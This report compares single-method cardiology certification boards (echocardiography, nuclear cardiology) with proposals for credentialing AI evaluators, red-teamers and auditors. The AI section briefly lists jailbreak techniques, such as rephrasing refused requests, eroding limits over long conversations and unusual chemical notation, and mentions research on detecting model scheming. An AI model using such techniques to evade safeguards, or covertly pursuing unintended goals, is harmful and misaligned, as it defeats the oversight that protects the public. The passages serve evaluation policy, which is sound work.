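# Cardiology's imaging and stress-test certification boards as a model for credentialing AI evaluators and red-teamers

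## Kinds of credential, and what AI evaluators do

People who act on the results of heart tests or AI safety tests usually cannot check those results themselves. In the United States, many physicians who interpret heart tests hold a certificate in a single method, such as ultrasound, from a small private board that examines candidates in little else. Should people likewise need a certificate in a particular method before they run AI safety tests that others rely on? The answer depends partly on the kind of credential. People use "licensed", "certified" and "accredited" loosely in debates about AI, but the terms differ a good deal in legal force.

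### Five kinds of credential

A cardiologist at a hospital in Ohio has a medical licence from the state. A licence is government permission that a person must have to do the work at all. Hers covers the practice of medicine without limiting her to particular specialties, so licensing law would have allowed her to start reading ultrasound scans of the heart the day she received it.

Certification is a body's statement that a person has met its standard of training, experience and examination. It is voluntary unless an employer, insurer or other party requires it. The Ohio cardiologist holds two certificates. Her general board certification covers cardiology as a specialty. The second, from a separate board, covers only echocardiography (heart ultrasound), and she earned it through an examination and a period of practice in that method. Its scope, the range of work a credential covers, is much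 narrower.

The American Board of Medical Specialties' (ABMS) *Evaluating Board Certification Programs* (2025) warns that certification programmes vary in quality, and urges policymakers and health care organisations to adopt a common definition of a legitimate one. The ABMS is the umbrella body for the main specialty boards, so a stricter definition would probably favour its own members. The warning is still fair, because a certificate's value depends largely on the standard behind it.

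Privileging is a hospital's decision on which procedures a particular clinician may perform there. The cardiologist's hospital lets her interpret echocardiograms and supervise stress tests, but not implant pacemakers. If she wants to read scans at another hospital, she has to apply for privileges there too. Hospitals also review outcomes and can suspend privileges over safety concerns, according to a comparison of clinicians with medical AI by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

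Accreditation recognises that an organisation, such as a laboratory or testing firm, is competent to do a kind of work. An outside body accredited her echocardiography laboratory after reviewing its equipment, staff qualifications, written procedures and a sample of finished studies. The laboratory keeps its accreditation if she leaves. Registration is entry on an official list, which may or may not require proof of competence. She is on a federal list of health care providers under a number that insurers use for billing, and the government issued that number without checking whether she could read heart scans.

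These credentials are easiest to tell apart by what would happen if she lost them. If the state revokes her licence, she must stop practising medicine there, whatever other credentials she holds. If her echocardiography certificate lapses, licensing law still allows her to read scans, and any consequences depend on the hospital and whoever pays for the test. If the hospital suspends her privileges, she cannot work there, though she may still have a valid licence and two valid certificates. If the laboratory loses its accreditation, her skills do not change. The echocardiography certificate has little legal force of its own, but it is her only credential based on an examination devoted to heart ultrasound.

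### Three tests of the heart

Cardiologists call each technical method of examining the heart a modality. In an echocardiogram, the operator holds an ultrasound probe against the chest to get moving pictures of the heart's chambers and valves. These show how strongly the heart pumps, whether its walls move normally, and whether a valve leaks or has narrowed. A standard echocardiogram gives only indirect evidence about the arteries that feed the heart muscle.

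A nuclear perfusion scan shows how well blood reaches the heart muscle. A technologist injects a small amount of radioactive tracer, and a camera records where it goes. The muscle takes up the tracer roughly in proportion to its blood supply. The laboratory usually takes one set of images at rest and another after making the heart work harder. A region that looks normal at rest but faint under stress suggests a narrowed artery, and one that looks faint both times suggests a scar from an old heart attack.

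In an exercise stress test, the patient walks on a treadmill or pedals a bicycle while staff monitor the heart's electrical tracing, blood pressure and symptoms. Certain changes in the tracing suggest that the heart muscle is not getting enough blood. For patients who cannot exercise, a physician can give a drug that speeds up the heart or widens its arteries, generally with imaging to show the effect. Stress testing therefore often includes an echocardiogram or a nuclear scan.

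The basic reason for certifying physicians in single methods is that the skills overlap only partly. Learning to judge leaky valves on a moving ultrasound image doesn't teach a physician to tell a real defect on a nuclear scan from a shadow cast by breast tissue.

### Evaluation, red-teaming and audit

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. An AI audit is an outside check of an AI system or its developer against stated criteria, and it may include evaluations.

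Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, uses a similar claim as an example in its August 2025 report on outside assessment. An evaluator might give the model a fixed set of questions about laboratory procedures and score the answers. The score depends heavily on elicitation, the evaluator's effort to bring out the model's full ability, so a low score may only mean that the evaluator prompted the model badly. The test could also have low construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure, because questions about pathogens may pick up general knowledge of microbiology and miss the ability to make a weapon.

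A red-teamer would instead take the model with its safeguards switched on and look for a way around them. The Forum's report lists typical techniques, including rephrasing a refused request, eroding the model's limits over a long conversation, and writing the name of a chemical in an unusual notation. An auditor would start from the company's claim and its records, and check whether the company ran the tests it describes, whether it ran them on the model it released, and whether the results support the conclusion.

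These activities overlap, and red-teaming is the least clearly defined of them. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* traces the term to military war games, in which American "blue teams" faced enemy "red teams". Cybersecurity firms then adopted it for exercises in which skilled hackers try to break into a specific physical or digital target. CSET finds the term less precise in AI, where many people use it for any attempt to make a model produce unwanted output. A hacker generally knows when a break-in has worked, but an AI red team that finds nothing has learned only that these testers did not find a way through in the time they had. The Frontier Model Forum concedes this and says outcomes depend heavily on the testers' skill and creativity.

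"Audit" has a firmer meaning in other industries than it does so far in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. It distinguishes evaluation, which measures or analyses properties of a system or company, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. By the paper's demanding definition, which requires deep access to non-public information, frontier AI auditing did not yet exist in December 2025. However, the paper counts a review by the non-profit evaluator METR of a risk report from the AI company Anthropic among the first audits at the lowest of its four levels of assurance.

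*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the research literature, supports this. It sets three conditions for an audit: independent auditors, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and assessment of the whole system and its risks. More than half of the documents in the review do not specify a role for the auditor, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. In aviation, by contrast, outside auditors must complete training in a named quality-management standard. Over 66% of the AI audits in the review are concepts or proposals, so the figures describe a young research field more than working auditors. The review nonetheless concludes that what researchers call audits mostly resemble evaluations.

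### Who does the work

Developers' own teams do much of the testing. The Frontier Model Forum describes a common two-stage process. The team first checks whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability and, if it has, tests whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. These teams know the system best, but they work for a company that wants to release it, and Brundage and colleagues worry about pressure on them to narrow their tests or sign off early.

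Government institutes make up another group. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and, according to Brundage and colleagues, found safety problems that the developers then addressed. Nine countries and the European Union coordinate such work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) is the network's first guidance for outside evaluators, and UK AISI (2026) presents it as support for a growing field.

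Outside government, METR designs task suites to measure whether models can do AI research autonomously, and Apollo Research specialises in detecting scheming, a model's covert pursuit of goals its makers did not intend. Commercial firms also sell evaluations. Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* presents the data company's agreement with the American institute, since renamed, as a way for governments to avoid building their own costly testing facilities. Smaller firms often test finished products rather than the underlying models. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, a set of interviews by an AI policy group, gives the example of an AI agent that decides whether a customer's challenge to an insurance decision is valid.

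Academics and independent researchers mostly work with the same access as any customer. Some hold back from testing because they fear that a developer will suspend their accounts or take legal action. Brundage and colleagues propose legal and contractual protection for good-faith research to address this.

Buyers have trouble telling good evaluators from bad ones. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that nobody can tell from the outside whether a company is equipped for the work, and that impressive online profiles prove little. Fathom describes a market that relies on reputation and personal networks.

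An evaluator's independence is also hard to judge because the meanings of the usual labels vary. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) defines them clearly. In first-party assessment, a company assesses its own products or practices. In second-party assessment, the assessor has a contract with the company. In third-party assessment, the assessor has no contract with the company, and a government or similar institution might appoint the assessor. Groves et al. acknowledge that the line between second and third party is often blurred in practice.

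Others define "third party" differently. The Frontier Model Forum applies the term to outside assessors whom developers engage, many of whom would count as second-party under the stricter definition. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN, another of Fathom's interviewees, calls audit firms the second party and reserves an outside role for the accreditors who supervise them. Anyone who reads that a "third party" tested a model therefore still needs to know who chose the tester, who paid, and who could stop publication. A personal certificate could show that an evaluator knows how to run a test, but it would not answer those questions or show that the evaluator is free to report a bad result.

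### Where the comparison with cardiology stands

Nobody appears to have proposed the cardiology boards as a model for credentialing AI evaluators. Published proposals more often draw on financial audit and product testing. Brundage and colleagues take lessons from both, as well as from food safety, aviation and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system), and find perhaps the richest analogies in financial audit. Fathom calls financial audit perhaps the closest analogy, and says AI lacks the kind of signal that a safety mark gives on a toaster. It adds that both comparisons are limited, because a financial auditor examines a fixed set of books and a toaster behaves much the same from day to day, whereas an AI system can give different answers to the same question and may change with every update.

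A product mark and an accountant's licence are also weak analogies for a certificate that one person holds in one method, because the mark applies to the product and the licence covers a whole profession.

Some proposals come close to that idea without mentioning cardiology. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a programme with a basic tier for all auditors and specialty endorsements that might cover capability evaluation, alignment, cybersecurity or biosecurity. It calls this accreditation, though for individuals the medical term would be certification. Groves and colleagues, who interviewed 15 practitioners and experts, recommend certification in modular "tracks". Their interviewees disagreed about who should run such a scheme, and some doubted that it would raise standards enough. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) advises auditors to concentrate on one or two subfields so that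 the field matures faster, which is specialisation without a certificate. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* looks towards a professional "certification or registration" scheme but does not settle which. The choice matters a good deal because registration need not involve any proof of skill.

Medicine has also inspired proposals to credential machines, or people other than AI evaluators. In *Setting a Higher Bar*, the legal scholar Sharma (2023) would require engineers who build AI to hold a licence, with penalties up to revocation and liability for malpractice. Sharma cites cardiologists' specialty certificates as an example of government leaving technical judgements to qualified experts. Sharma (2025) develops the case in a law review article. The licence would be a legal requirement for building AI, whereas cardiology boards cannot bar uncertified people from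 the work.

The US Food and Drug Administration is considering whether to assess medical devices that use generative AI somewhat as hospitals and boards assess clinicians. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency's August 2026 discussion paper on a "competency-based approach", which would combine benchmark tests with confirmation in clinical use. A researcher interviewed by Penn LDI goes further and describes licensing a medical AI for a defined scope after it passes the examinations that doctors take and works for a period under supervision. Under both approaches, the AI system would receive the credential, and the people who set and mark its tests would not need a new one.

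The analogy between cardiology boards and AI evaluators therefore still needs testing. It has some initial plausibility, because red-teaming results vary with the tester's skill and because biosecurity and cybersecurity evaluations need different expertise. The main reason for doubt is that an examining board needs an agreed procedure to examine people on. Echocardiography is an established test, but Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that in every engagement she has to help the client work out what a good result would be.

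## How a board certifies one imaging method

Physicians had been using ultrasound to examine the heart for about forty years before they could take a test in it. The American Society of Echocardiography, their professional society, dates from 1975 and first tried out a test for physicians in 1995, according to its *About Us* page. Nuclear perfusion scanning came into clinical use in the 1970s, about twenty years before physicians could take a test in that method. By then both methods had written standards, although some were very new. Cerqueira (1997), in *Here in the USA*, cites American guidelines on exercise testing from 1986 and on radionuclide imaging from 1995. The first common training guidelines for cardiologists also came out in 1995, a year before the first regular examination in either method.

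### Two boards and their early critics

Arthur Weyman, who founded the cardiac ultrasound laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital, led the echocardiography society from 1991 to 1993. As heart ultrasound spread, he worried that studies varied too much and that some were poor. Tests already existed for sonographers, the technicians who do much of the scanning, and Weyman wanted something similar for the physicians who interpret the studies.

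Alan Pearlman, a later president, tells the story in the American Society of Echocardiography's *Echo Magazine* (2023). Weyman's committee decided that the examination would document "special competency" and that failing it should not imply incompetence. In June 1995 the committee gave a pilot examination to 100 people, including 11 anaesthesiologists and 10 sonographers. Scores ranged from 34% to 80%. The committee then checked all 245 questions and found only one statistically unsound. A separate corporation, which the society had set up on its lawyer's advice, ran the first official examination in June 1996.

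Anaesthesiologists objected almost at once. Many of them monitored the heart during surgery with transoesophageal echocardiography, in which the operator passes a probe down the patient's gullet. The Society of Cardiovascular Anesthesiologists' *Formation of National Board of Echocardiography (NBE)* describes their fear that hospitals would require the cardiologists' examination for this work, even though that examination barely covered surgery. They wrote their own, and 185 of the 243 physicians who took it in April 1998 passed. That November the two groups merged their examinations under the National Board of Echocardiography (NBE), with equal representation and a presidency that rotates between the specialties. The NBE dates its founding to 1996, when its first parent corporation began.

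The NBE states that its certificate is "not intended to restrict the practice of echocardiography". The anaesthesiologists had evidently doubted that the test would stay voluntary. The board began certifying adult echocardiographers in 2001, but it granted anaesthesiologists the first perioperative certificates (for work around surgery) only in 2004, because cardiac anaesthesia had no agreed training standard until 2002.

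The nuclear board had a rougher start. The American Society of Nuclear Cardiology founded the board's forerunner, the Certification Council of Nuclear Cardiology, in 1996, partly because cardiologists were treating permission to handle radioactive material as proof that they could read scans. The main society of nuclear medicine specialists refused to send a representative because it wanted a certificate approved by the ABMS. ABMS subspecialty certificates required at least a year of extra accredited training, while the new examination accepted four to six months. Frans Wackers, the council's president, agreed that a year would be better but thought it would deter most of the cardiologists already doing the work.

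The council went ahead that September with a four-hour exam of 200 multiple-choice questions. Physicians who finished training before July 1998 could qualify on equivalent experience. The board, now called the Certification Board of Nuclear Cardiology (CBNC), has since ended that option for US-trained applicants. CBNC's *Certification and Recertification How to Apply Guide* lists formal training as their only route since 2009. The early leniency brought in experienced practitioners, but for a period the same certificate stood for two kinds of preparation.

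### One candidate's route through nuclear cardiology

American cardiology training has three levels. Level 1 introduces a method, Level 2 prepares a physician to perform or interpret it in practice, and Level 3 is for people who will run laboratories or train others. *COCATS 4 Task Force 6 Nuclear Cardiology*, the societies' 2015 training guideline, places Level 3 beyond the usual three-year cardiology fellowship. The CBNC certifies at Level 2.

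Suppose a physician in the last year of her fellowship applies to the CBNC in the summer of 2026. The board ordinarily requires an unrestricted medical licence and current certification in cardiology, nuclear medicine or radiology. She has only a training licence and has not yet taken her cardiology boards, but the CBNC's rules for testamurs let her sit the examination if her programme director confirms that she is in good standing.

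It makes no such allowance on nuclear training, which she must finish before she applies. Level 2 takes at least 700 hours over at least four months, or six where the laboratory sees fewer patients. Eighty of those hours are classroom and laboratory teaching in subjects such as radiation physics, radiation biology and the mathematics of radioactivity. The other 620 are supervised work where staff use radioactive materials: unpacking deliveries, measuring doses, checking instruments and containing spills. The total follows federal rules on radioactive material, which also specify what the training must cover. *CBNC Eligibility and Resources*, from Inteleos, the non-profit that now runs the board, warns that a trainee can reach 700 hours and still have missed required topics.

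She must also interpret 300 cases under supervision. For at least 30 patients, she must compare the nuclear result with images of the arteries from a catheter study or a CT scan. This is probably the most instructive part of the training, because she learns where her readings were wrong. She must also do hands-on work with 30 patients, from preparing the tracer to writing the report, and 25 of them must be having perfusion scans.

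The Certification Board of Nuclear Cardiology (CBNC) learns about a candidate's training mainly from a letter by her preceptor, usually the director of her fellowship or of its nuclear laboratory. The preceptor attests that she completed the training and can work independently with radioactive materials. She keeps a logbook but does not send it in. The board requires preceptors to file evidence about their programmes every three years, and it audits a random sample of applications.

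The application costs $1,195, or $2,300 at the last deadline. In November or December the candidate goes to a commercial test centre, where staff scan her palm, and answers 160 four-option multiple-choice questions in four hours. Many include still images or video. She needs 555 to pass, on a scale from 300 to 700. According to Inteleos' *Certification Board of Nuclear Cardiology (CBNC)*, this score is not a percentage and is not graded on a curve, so she is not competing with the other candidates. If she fails three times, she must do at least four more weeks of supervised training and read 100 more cases before trying again. After six failures she has to repeat Level 2.

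A first-time candidate will probably pass the exam. The first-time pass rate rose from 89% in 2018 to 95% in 2025. On its *Certification Board of Nuclear Cardiology™ (CBNC™)* page, APCA, the board's parent body, describes the certificate as a mark of mastery and excellence, but an exam that so many first-time candidates pass does little to distinguish among them. Most of the selection, if there is any, happens earlier, when physicians enter and finish accredited training.

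After passing the exam, she is a testamur and has no official certification standing. She has six years to send the CBNC proof of a full licence and a specialty certificate, and it then makes her a diplomate. Her CBNC certificate expires ten years after the day she passed. If she passes in December 2026 and becomes a diplomate three years later, the certificate expires in December 2036, after she has been a diplomate for seven years.

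Published pages, including the board's own, disagree about how long a nuclear certificate lasts. One line of the board's eligibility page gives ten years and two months, but the rest of that page and the 2026 application guide give ten years, counted for testamurs from the date of passing. Ten years is the safer figure, and it applies to anyone who passes in 2026 or earlier.

Annual maintenance will replace the ten-yearly recertification examination on 1 January 2027, according to APCA's *A new pathway to maintain your CBCCT, CBCMR, or CBNC certification*. Physicians who pass their first examination from 2027 onwards will enter the annual scheme directly, and existing diplomates will join when their ten-year certification expires. Each year they will confirm that they hold a valid licence, disclose any disciplinary action, pay a fee and pass a knowledge check, with continuing education spread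 over three years. Inteleos' *SKILLS Platform* describes the check as a series of online quizzes with a cumulative target of 80%. The last recertification examination, which has about 100 questions, closes on 29 December 2026.

### Several certificates in echocardiography

The NBE divides its field more finely, with separate examinations for adult echocardiography, critical care, and basic and advanced perioperative work. The basic perioperative exam covers only "non-diagnostic" monitoring during surgery, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Faculty Residents and Fellows Pass NBE Basic PTER Exam*. An anaesthesiologist who passes has shown knowledge of how to monitor the heart during an operation, but not of how to diagnose heart disease.

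A standard adult echocardiogram is transthoracic, meaning the scan is done through the chest wall, and the board recognises transoesophageal and stress studies as additional skills. O*NET OnLine's *Certification* listings, from the US government's occupational database, include one NBE certificate for transthoracic plus stress work and another for comprehensive echocardiography, which covers all three. Candidates sit the same adult examination for each certificate, and their documented cases determine which one they get.

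UW Cardiology Fellows (2023), a guide for trainees at the University of Washington, gives the Level 2 figures as 150 transthoracic studies performed, 300 interpreted, 50 transoesophageal studies and 100 stress tests. About half of the fellows there take the exam after their second year, before they finish training, to leave time for other boards later.

A testamur in echocardiography may have much less training than a testamur in nuclear cardiology. The nuclear cardiology testamur has completed Level 2 training but lacks a full licence or a specialty certificate. The NBE lets any licensed physician take the adult echocardiography exam, so an echocardiography testamur may never have done the scans required for certification.

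The NBE dropped its ten-yearly recertification examination before the nuclear board did. The American Society of Echocardiography's *Now Open 2024 Review Course Registration* (2024) said that candidates who passed in 2024 would keep their diplomate status through annual assessment from 2025. The assessment programme began in July 2024 with 12 questions a quarter, according to Subedi's blog post *National Board of Echocardiography (NBE) Introduces MOCE* (2024). O*NET's listing of ten-year renewal for these certificates is out of date.

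### Where the questions come from

Before a board can examine people on a job, it has to decide what the job consists of. Boards usually do this through a practice analysis, in which experts draft a list of tasks and practitioners check it in a survey. The Caviart Group's *Nuclear Cardiology Job/Task Analysis Report* (2017) describes how the CBNC did this. Over two days in August 2016, a panel of experienced practitioners described what a newly certified nuclear cardiologist should be able to do, then listed the tasks, from choosing the right test to responding to a radiation emergency.

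The board emailed a survey to 9,617 certificate holders and got 595 usable replies. The Caviart Group did not calculate a response rate, because it could not tell how many emails arrived. The usable replies come to about 7% of those that did not bounce. Respondents said how often a newly certified physician would perform each task and rated its importance from 1 to 5. A task stayed in automatically if it met these conditions:

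- at least 51% of respondents expected the new physician to do it at least occasionally
- its average importance was above 3
- the standard deviation of the importance ratings, a measure of disagreement, was no higher than 1.5

Every task passed on frequency and agreement, but six fell short on importance and went back to the panel for review. The survey confirmed nearly everything the experts had listed, so their choices in that two-day meeting shaped the examination more than the 595 replies did. Only physicians who already held the certificate were invited to reply, which left out those who read nuclear scans without one and the doctors who order the scans.

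The panel's final weights were 35% for interpretation, 32% for performing the test, 20% for selecting it and 13% for radiation safety. CBNC's *Nuclear Cardiology Examination Content Outline* (2026) has the same weights. The board's most recent practice analysis dates from 2017. Nine years is a long time between surveys, though the board can update individual questions in the meantime.

A committee writes the questions. *Assessing Competence in Critical Care Echocardiography* (2021) reports that, for the NBE's critical care exam, experts from eight professional societies each drafted questions on topics in their own area. They then debated the drafts in person, while editors and measurement specialists from the National Board of Medical Examiners supervised. The nuclear board also tests new questions by including them unscored in live exams, and it modifies or drops those that perform badly.

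The last step is setting the pass mark. ESC's *Nuclear Cardiology* page, on the equivalent European examination, explains the principle that the mark corresponds to the minimum knowledge a physician needs for practice. In one common method, judges imagine a candidate who is only just good enough and estimate that person's chance of getting each question right. If the estimates average 65% on a 160-question paper, the raw pass mark is 104. Converting raw marks to a fixed scale then adjusts for differences in difficulty between years. All of this relies on judges agreeing on what a barely competent reader knows, and on experts agreeing on the best answer to each question.

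### What a multiple-choice paper leaves out

The nuclear outline lists tasks such as "Administer radiopharmaceuticals" and "Acquire images" alongside the knowledge that the examination can actually test, such as stress protocols, tracers and when to stop a test. A candidate can know when to stop a stress test and still be slow to notice that a patient has reached that point. Questions built on images come closer to real interpretation, but they still offer four answers. A physician reading images in practice has no list of options and may miss a finding that she would have recognised on one.

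The boards judge practical skill by case numbers and supervisors' letters, both of which are weak evidence. Mayo (2011), in *Training in critical care echocardiography*, observes that learners differ widely in natural ability, that some lack the coordination to handle the probe, and that a numerical target can encourage them to rush through many poor scans. The American Society of Echocardiography's 2023 training guideline for ultrasound during heart procedures also puts demonstrated skill above time spent in training and number of cases performed. The letters also create a conflict of interest. Mayo argues that a certifying body should be completely independent of the training system, but a nuclear cardiology candidate's own programme director normally vouches for her practical competence.

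Some programmes do test hands-on scanning. In a Czech hospital's course, described in *Point-of-Care Cardiac Ultrasound Training Programme*, two examiners watch the candidate scan and then check the report for accuracy. The American College of Chest Physicians has combined a written test with scanning a live model and a portfolio of images that faculty accept or reject. It declined to call the result certification because it thought certification would have to involve an outside board. *Prospective assessment of a score for assessing basic critical-care transthoracic echocardiography skills* found that a score for hands-on ability predicted whether trainees would reach the right diagnosis and treatment. The study involved only 16 trainee doctors, and it left open whether the score was good enough for certification. Testing thousands of physicians this way would require many examiners, which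 may be the main reason the national boards still use computer-based tests.

### Who may hold the critical care certificate

Intensive care doctors use bedside ultrasound to find out quickly why a patient's blood pressure has collapsed, but in 2011 they could not earn an NBE certificate in this work. Mayo, an intensive care specialist, reported that they could take the adult examination, but the board certified only physicians who had completed a full cardiology fellowship and had no plan for a separate critical care track. Anaesthesiologists already had their own perioperative certificate. Mayo saw no reason in cardiology training to reserve the method for cardiologists.

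However, he thought only advanced critical care echocardiography, which is nearly as complex as a cardiologist's, needed independent certification. The basic version is one of many bedside skills. If it needed a certificate, he asked, why didn't managing a patient's airway, which is riskier and harder? The American Board of Internal Medicine, which certifies critical care specialists, had shown no interest in certifying either version, because a good examination costs too much to build for a skill that few of its members use.

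The NBE changed course and gave its first critical care examination in January 2019. Alerhand and Panebianco (2023), in *Advanced Critical Care Echocardiography*, describe the requirements for emergency physicians without a critical care fellowship. Besides passing the examination, these physicians need 750 hours of caring for critically ill patients and 150 complete heart scans, all within three years, with a log that a qualified supervisor has reviewed. Alerhand and Panebianco praise the certificate because it means the same thing whatever the holder's specialty. Panebianco helped develop the examination, so this is partly an insider's view, but a shared standard seems better than each specialty defining competence for itself.

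Emergency physicians who complete their residency after 31 December 2026 can no longer qualify through practice experience. Unless they add a critical care fellowship, they can pass the examination and become testamurs, but they cannot become certified as diplomates. A doctor who finishes that December and one who finishes the following June may scan equally well, but only the first can be certified without the fellowship. Boards commonly close such routes once formal training is available, as the nuclear board did in 2009, and any cutoff date can have this effect.

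Few people have completed the process so far. Guevarra and Greenstein (2025), in *Point-of-Care Ultrasonography in the Critical Care Unit*, count about 1,700 physicians who had taken the examination and about 1,360 who had passed, or 7% of American intensive care specialists. Of these, 300 had gone on to full certification. Most who passed have therefore shown that they know the subject but have yet to satisfy the board that they can do the scans. Guevarra and Greenstein expect the number of fully certified physicians to grow, because more applicants now do the required scans during their fellowships.

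The dispute over scope also involved terminology. In 2013 the American Society of Echocardiography advised against using any term containing "echocardiography" for the quick bedside scans that other specialists perform. It preferred "focused cardiac ultrasound" and wanted patients with new abnormal findings sent for a full study. After the NBE created its certificate, the society adopted the term "critical care echocardiography" in its own guidelines, though it still distinguished the bedside version from a standard echocardiogram.

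### Recognition, and too many certificates

Neither the NBE nor the CBNC is a member of the ABMS. They rely on the professional societies that created them and the larger boards whose certificates their candidates usually need first. Federal regulators also accept the initial nuclear certificate as evidence of training to handle radioactive material. By the time Edgerton (2016) reviewed the programme's history in *Certification by the Certification Board of Nuclear Cardiology*, many physicians finishing their training regarded the certificate as essential.

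The American Board of Internal Medicine certifies cardiologists. In 2024, the American College of Cardiology and four other heart societies applied to replace it in that role with an independent cardiovascular board within the ABMS system. The *American Board of Cardiovascular Medicine Application and Addendum* (2024) used the same training levels as the imaging boards and included forecasts of diplomates and examination income. The ABMS rejected the application in early 2025. The new board would have certified doctors in cardiology as a whole, so the single-method boards would probably have kept their role even if the ABMS had approved it.

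Their more immediate problem was the number of certificates one physician could collect. Someone who reads echocardiograms, nuclear scans, cardiac CT and cardiac MRI might hold four, each with its own fees and renewal rules. In 2026, the CBNC offered such physicians $50 off an $850 recertification fee. The methods had also begun to overlap. The nuclear outline now covers scanners that combine nuclear imaging with CT, and includes weighing a CT measure of calcium in the arteries alongside the perfusion scan.

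In February 2025 the NBE and Inteleos, which runs the nuclear, CT and MRI boards, formed the Cardiovascular Imaging Coalition. Inteleos (2025) said the reason was the time and expense of keeping several certificates. For physicians who use several methods, the partners planned a single renewal process based on patient cases with immediate feedback, and one office to manage the paperwork. Physicians who use only one method would keep their existing renewal schemes. The plan covered only renewal, so newcomers would still have to pass a separate initial examination in each method.

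## How a voluntary certificate comes to decide who may do a test

An American medical licence does not name imaging methods, so a dermatologist may lawfully read an echocardiogram without the echocardiography certificate. The American Society of Echocardiography's *Mandatory Laboratory Accreditation* objects that any provider in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, can perform echocardiograms and bill for them without meeting set standards for staff, equipment or quality. The society has an interest in such standards because its members would meet them more easily than most, but it describes the national position correctly.

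A narrow certificate becomes less optional when someone who controls something physicians need starts asking for it. In heart testing, what they need can be radioactive material, payment, or permission to work in a hospital.

### Radioactive material

A facility needs a government licence to possess the tracer that a nuclear perfusion scan requires. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency for civilian nuclear safety, issues these licences in some states. In the others, the state government issues them under a formal agreement with the NRC. Indiana became the 41st of these "Agreement States" in September 2026 and took over about 213 licences, according to an NRC announcement carried by Newsroom America. Most facilities therefore deal with a state inspector. Inteleos warns candidates for the nuclear certificate that training requirements vary between states and advises them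 to check locally.

Each facility must have an authorised user, a physician who uses the radioactive material or supervises its use. The federal rule for diagnostic imaging, 10 CFR 35.290, places the duty on the facility, which must make sure that its authorised users qualify. The eCFR's *Training for imaging and localization studies* sets out the routes:

- a certificate from a medical board whose process the NRC or an Agreement State has recognised
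- an existing authorisation for a wider range of uses, mainly treatments, plus experience with generators, the devices that produce short-lived tracers on site
- documents showing the same 700 hours of training that the nuclear board asks for, plus a written statement from an authorised user or residency director that the physician can carry out the safety duties independently

The NRC recognises the nuclear cardiology board and accepts its US certificates from 2000 onwards, including the version first issued in January 2026. The board won recognition before its much larger rivals, although it was six years old and outside the main specialty system. It is the only board under diagnostic imaging on the NRC's list from October 2002, and several other categories on that list have none. NRC's *Medical Use of Byproduct Material Recognition of Specialty Boards* (2005) explains that the other boards'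 programmes did not meet the 2002 rule's requirements for work experience and supervisors' statements, whereas the nuclear cardiology board had built its programme around that rule.

NRC recognition of a board's certificate is useful, but physicians can qualify without it. The NRC does not recognise American Board of Radiology certificates issued after 2023, so a radiologist who passed that board's examinations in 2025 has to qualify another way, most obviously by documenting the 700 hours. A physician without a recognised certificate has to show the regulator evidence of her training, instead of relying on a board to have examined her and reviewed it. The nuclear board, CBNC, also requires an authorised user to write or co-sign the preceptor's letter, according to its application guide, so the paperwork for the two routes is much alike.

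Certification does not automatically make a physician an authorised user. Under the present system, an NRC licence reviewer grants the approval when a facility applies to add her. The agency also reviews the boards. In a letter to one of them, *Certification Board of Nuclear Cardiology, Review of Specialty Board Continued Recognition*, the NRC asks the board to confirm that its programme still meets the criteria. The agency uses only original certificates, however, and does not consider recertification. If a physician's certification lapses ten years later, that may matter to her hospital, but it need not affect an authorisation she already holds.

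All of this concerns the safe handling of radioactive material. NRC's *Reducing Barriers to Medical Use Licensing*, a proposed rule from July 2026, states that the training is meant to ensure radiation safety, not medical competency. A physician who has never been an authorised user can interpret scans at a facility where a colleague holds that role. The certificate therefore has its strongest legal support in radiation safety, which is the smallest part of the nuclear cardiology examination and the least relevant to reading scans correctly.

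A facility now usually has to amend its licence to add an authorised user. Under the NRC's proposed rule, it would approve its own diagnostic users, keep a record of how each one qualified, and show the record to inspectors. Physicians who completed a residency in a radiation specialty would no longer need a fixed number of training hours, but they would still have to cover the required topics. The NRC would also drop hands-on generator work for diagnostic users, because few medical facilities still have generators for trainees to practise on. It would keep both the board route and the 700-hour route, and cardiologists would probably still need one of them, since a cardiology fellowship does not obviously count as a residency in a radiation specialty.

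A separate NRC proposal would put routine diagnostic nuclear medicine under a standard general licence and would again leave inspectors to verify users' qualifications. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which tracks the agency's rulemaking, gives 31 March 2027 as the planned date for the final medical rule. The effect on the certificate is hard to predict. A looser rule could make it more popular, because a hospital that must defend its choice of users to an inspector may find a recognised certificate the easiest evidence to produce.

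### Payment

Under the Medicare Improvements for Patients and Providers Act of 2008, Medicare pays for the technical component of "advanced diagnostic imaging" only if the supplier is accredited. The technical component covers the equipment, the staff and the making of the images. Medicare often pays separately for the professional component, which is the physician's interpretation. According to guidance from HHS, the federal health department, the accreditation requirement applies to everyone who supplies the technical component, including physicians who own their scanners. The law covers MRI, CT and nuclear medicine, including PET.

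The deadline was 1 January 2012, with no grace period. CMS's *Provisional Accreditation Status* explains that Congress gave CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, no power to offer one, so it cannot pay a new supplier that is still waiting for approval. Losing Medicare income could make a nuclear camera unaffordable for a cardiology practice with many patients over 65, so the payment rule could stop the practice from scanning without a ban.

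The law has large gaps. It leaves out hospital-based suppliers that bill through Medicare's hospital payment systems, according to the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals and other health care organisations. The same model of nuclear camera therefore needs accreditation under this law in a cardiologist's office but not in a hospital. The law also covers only the technical component of imaging, so a physician who only interprets images can collect her fee without accreditation.

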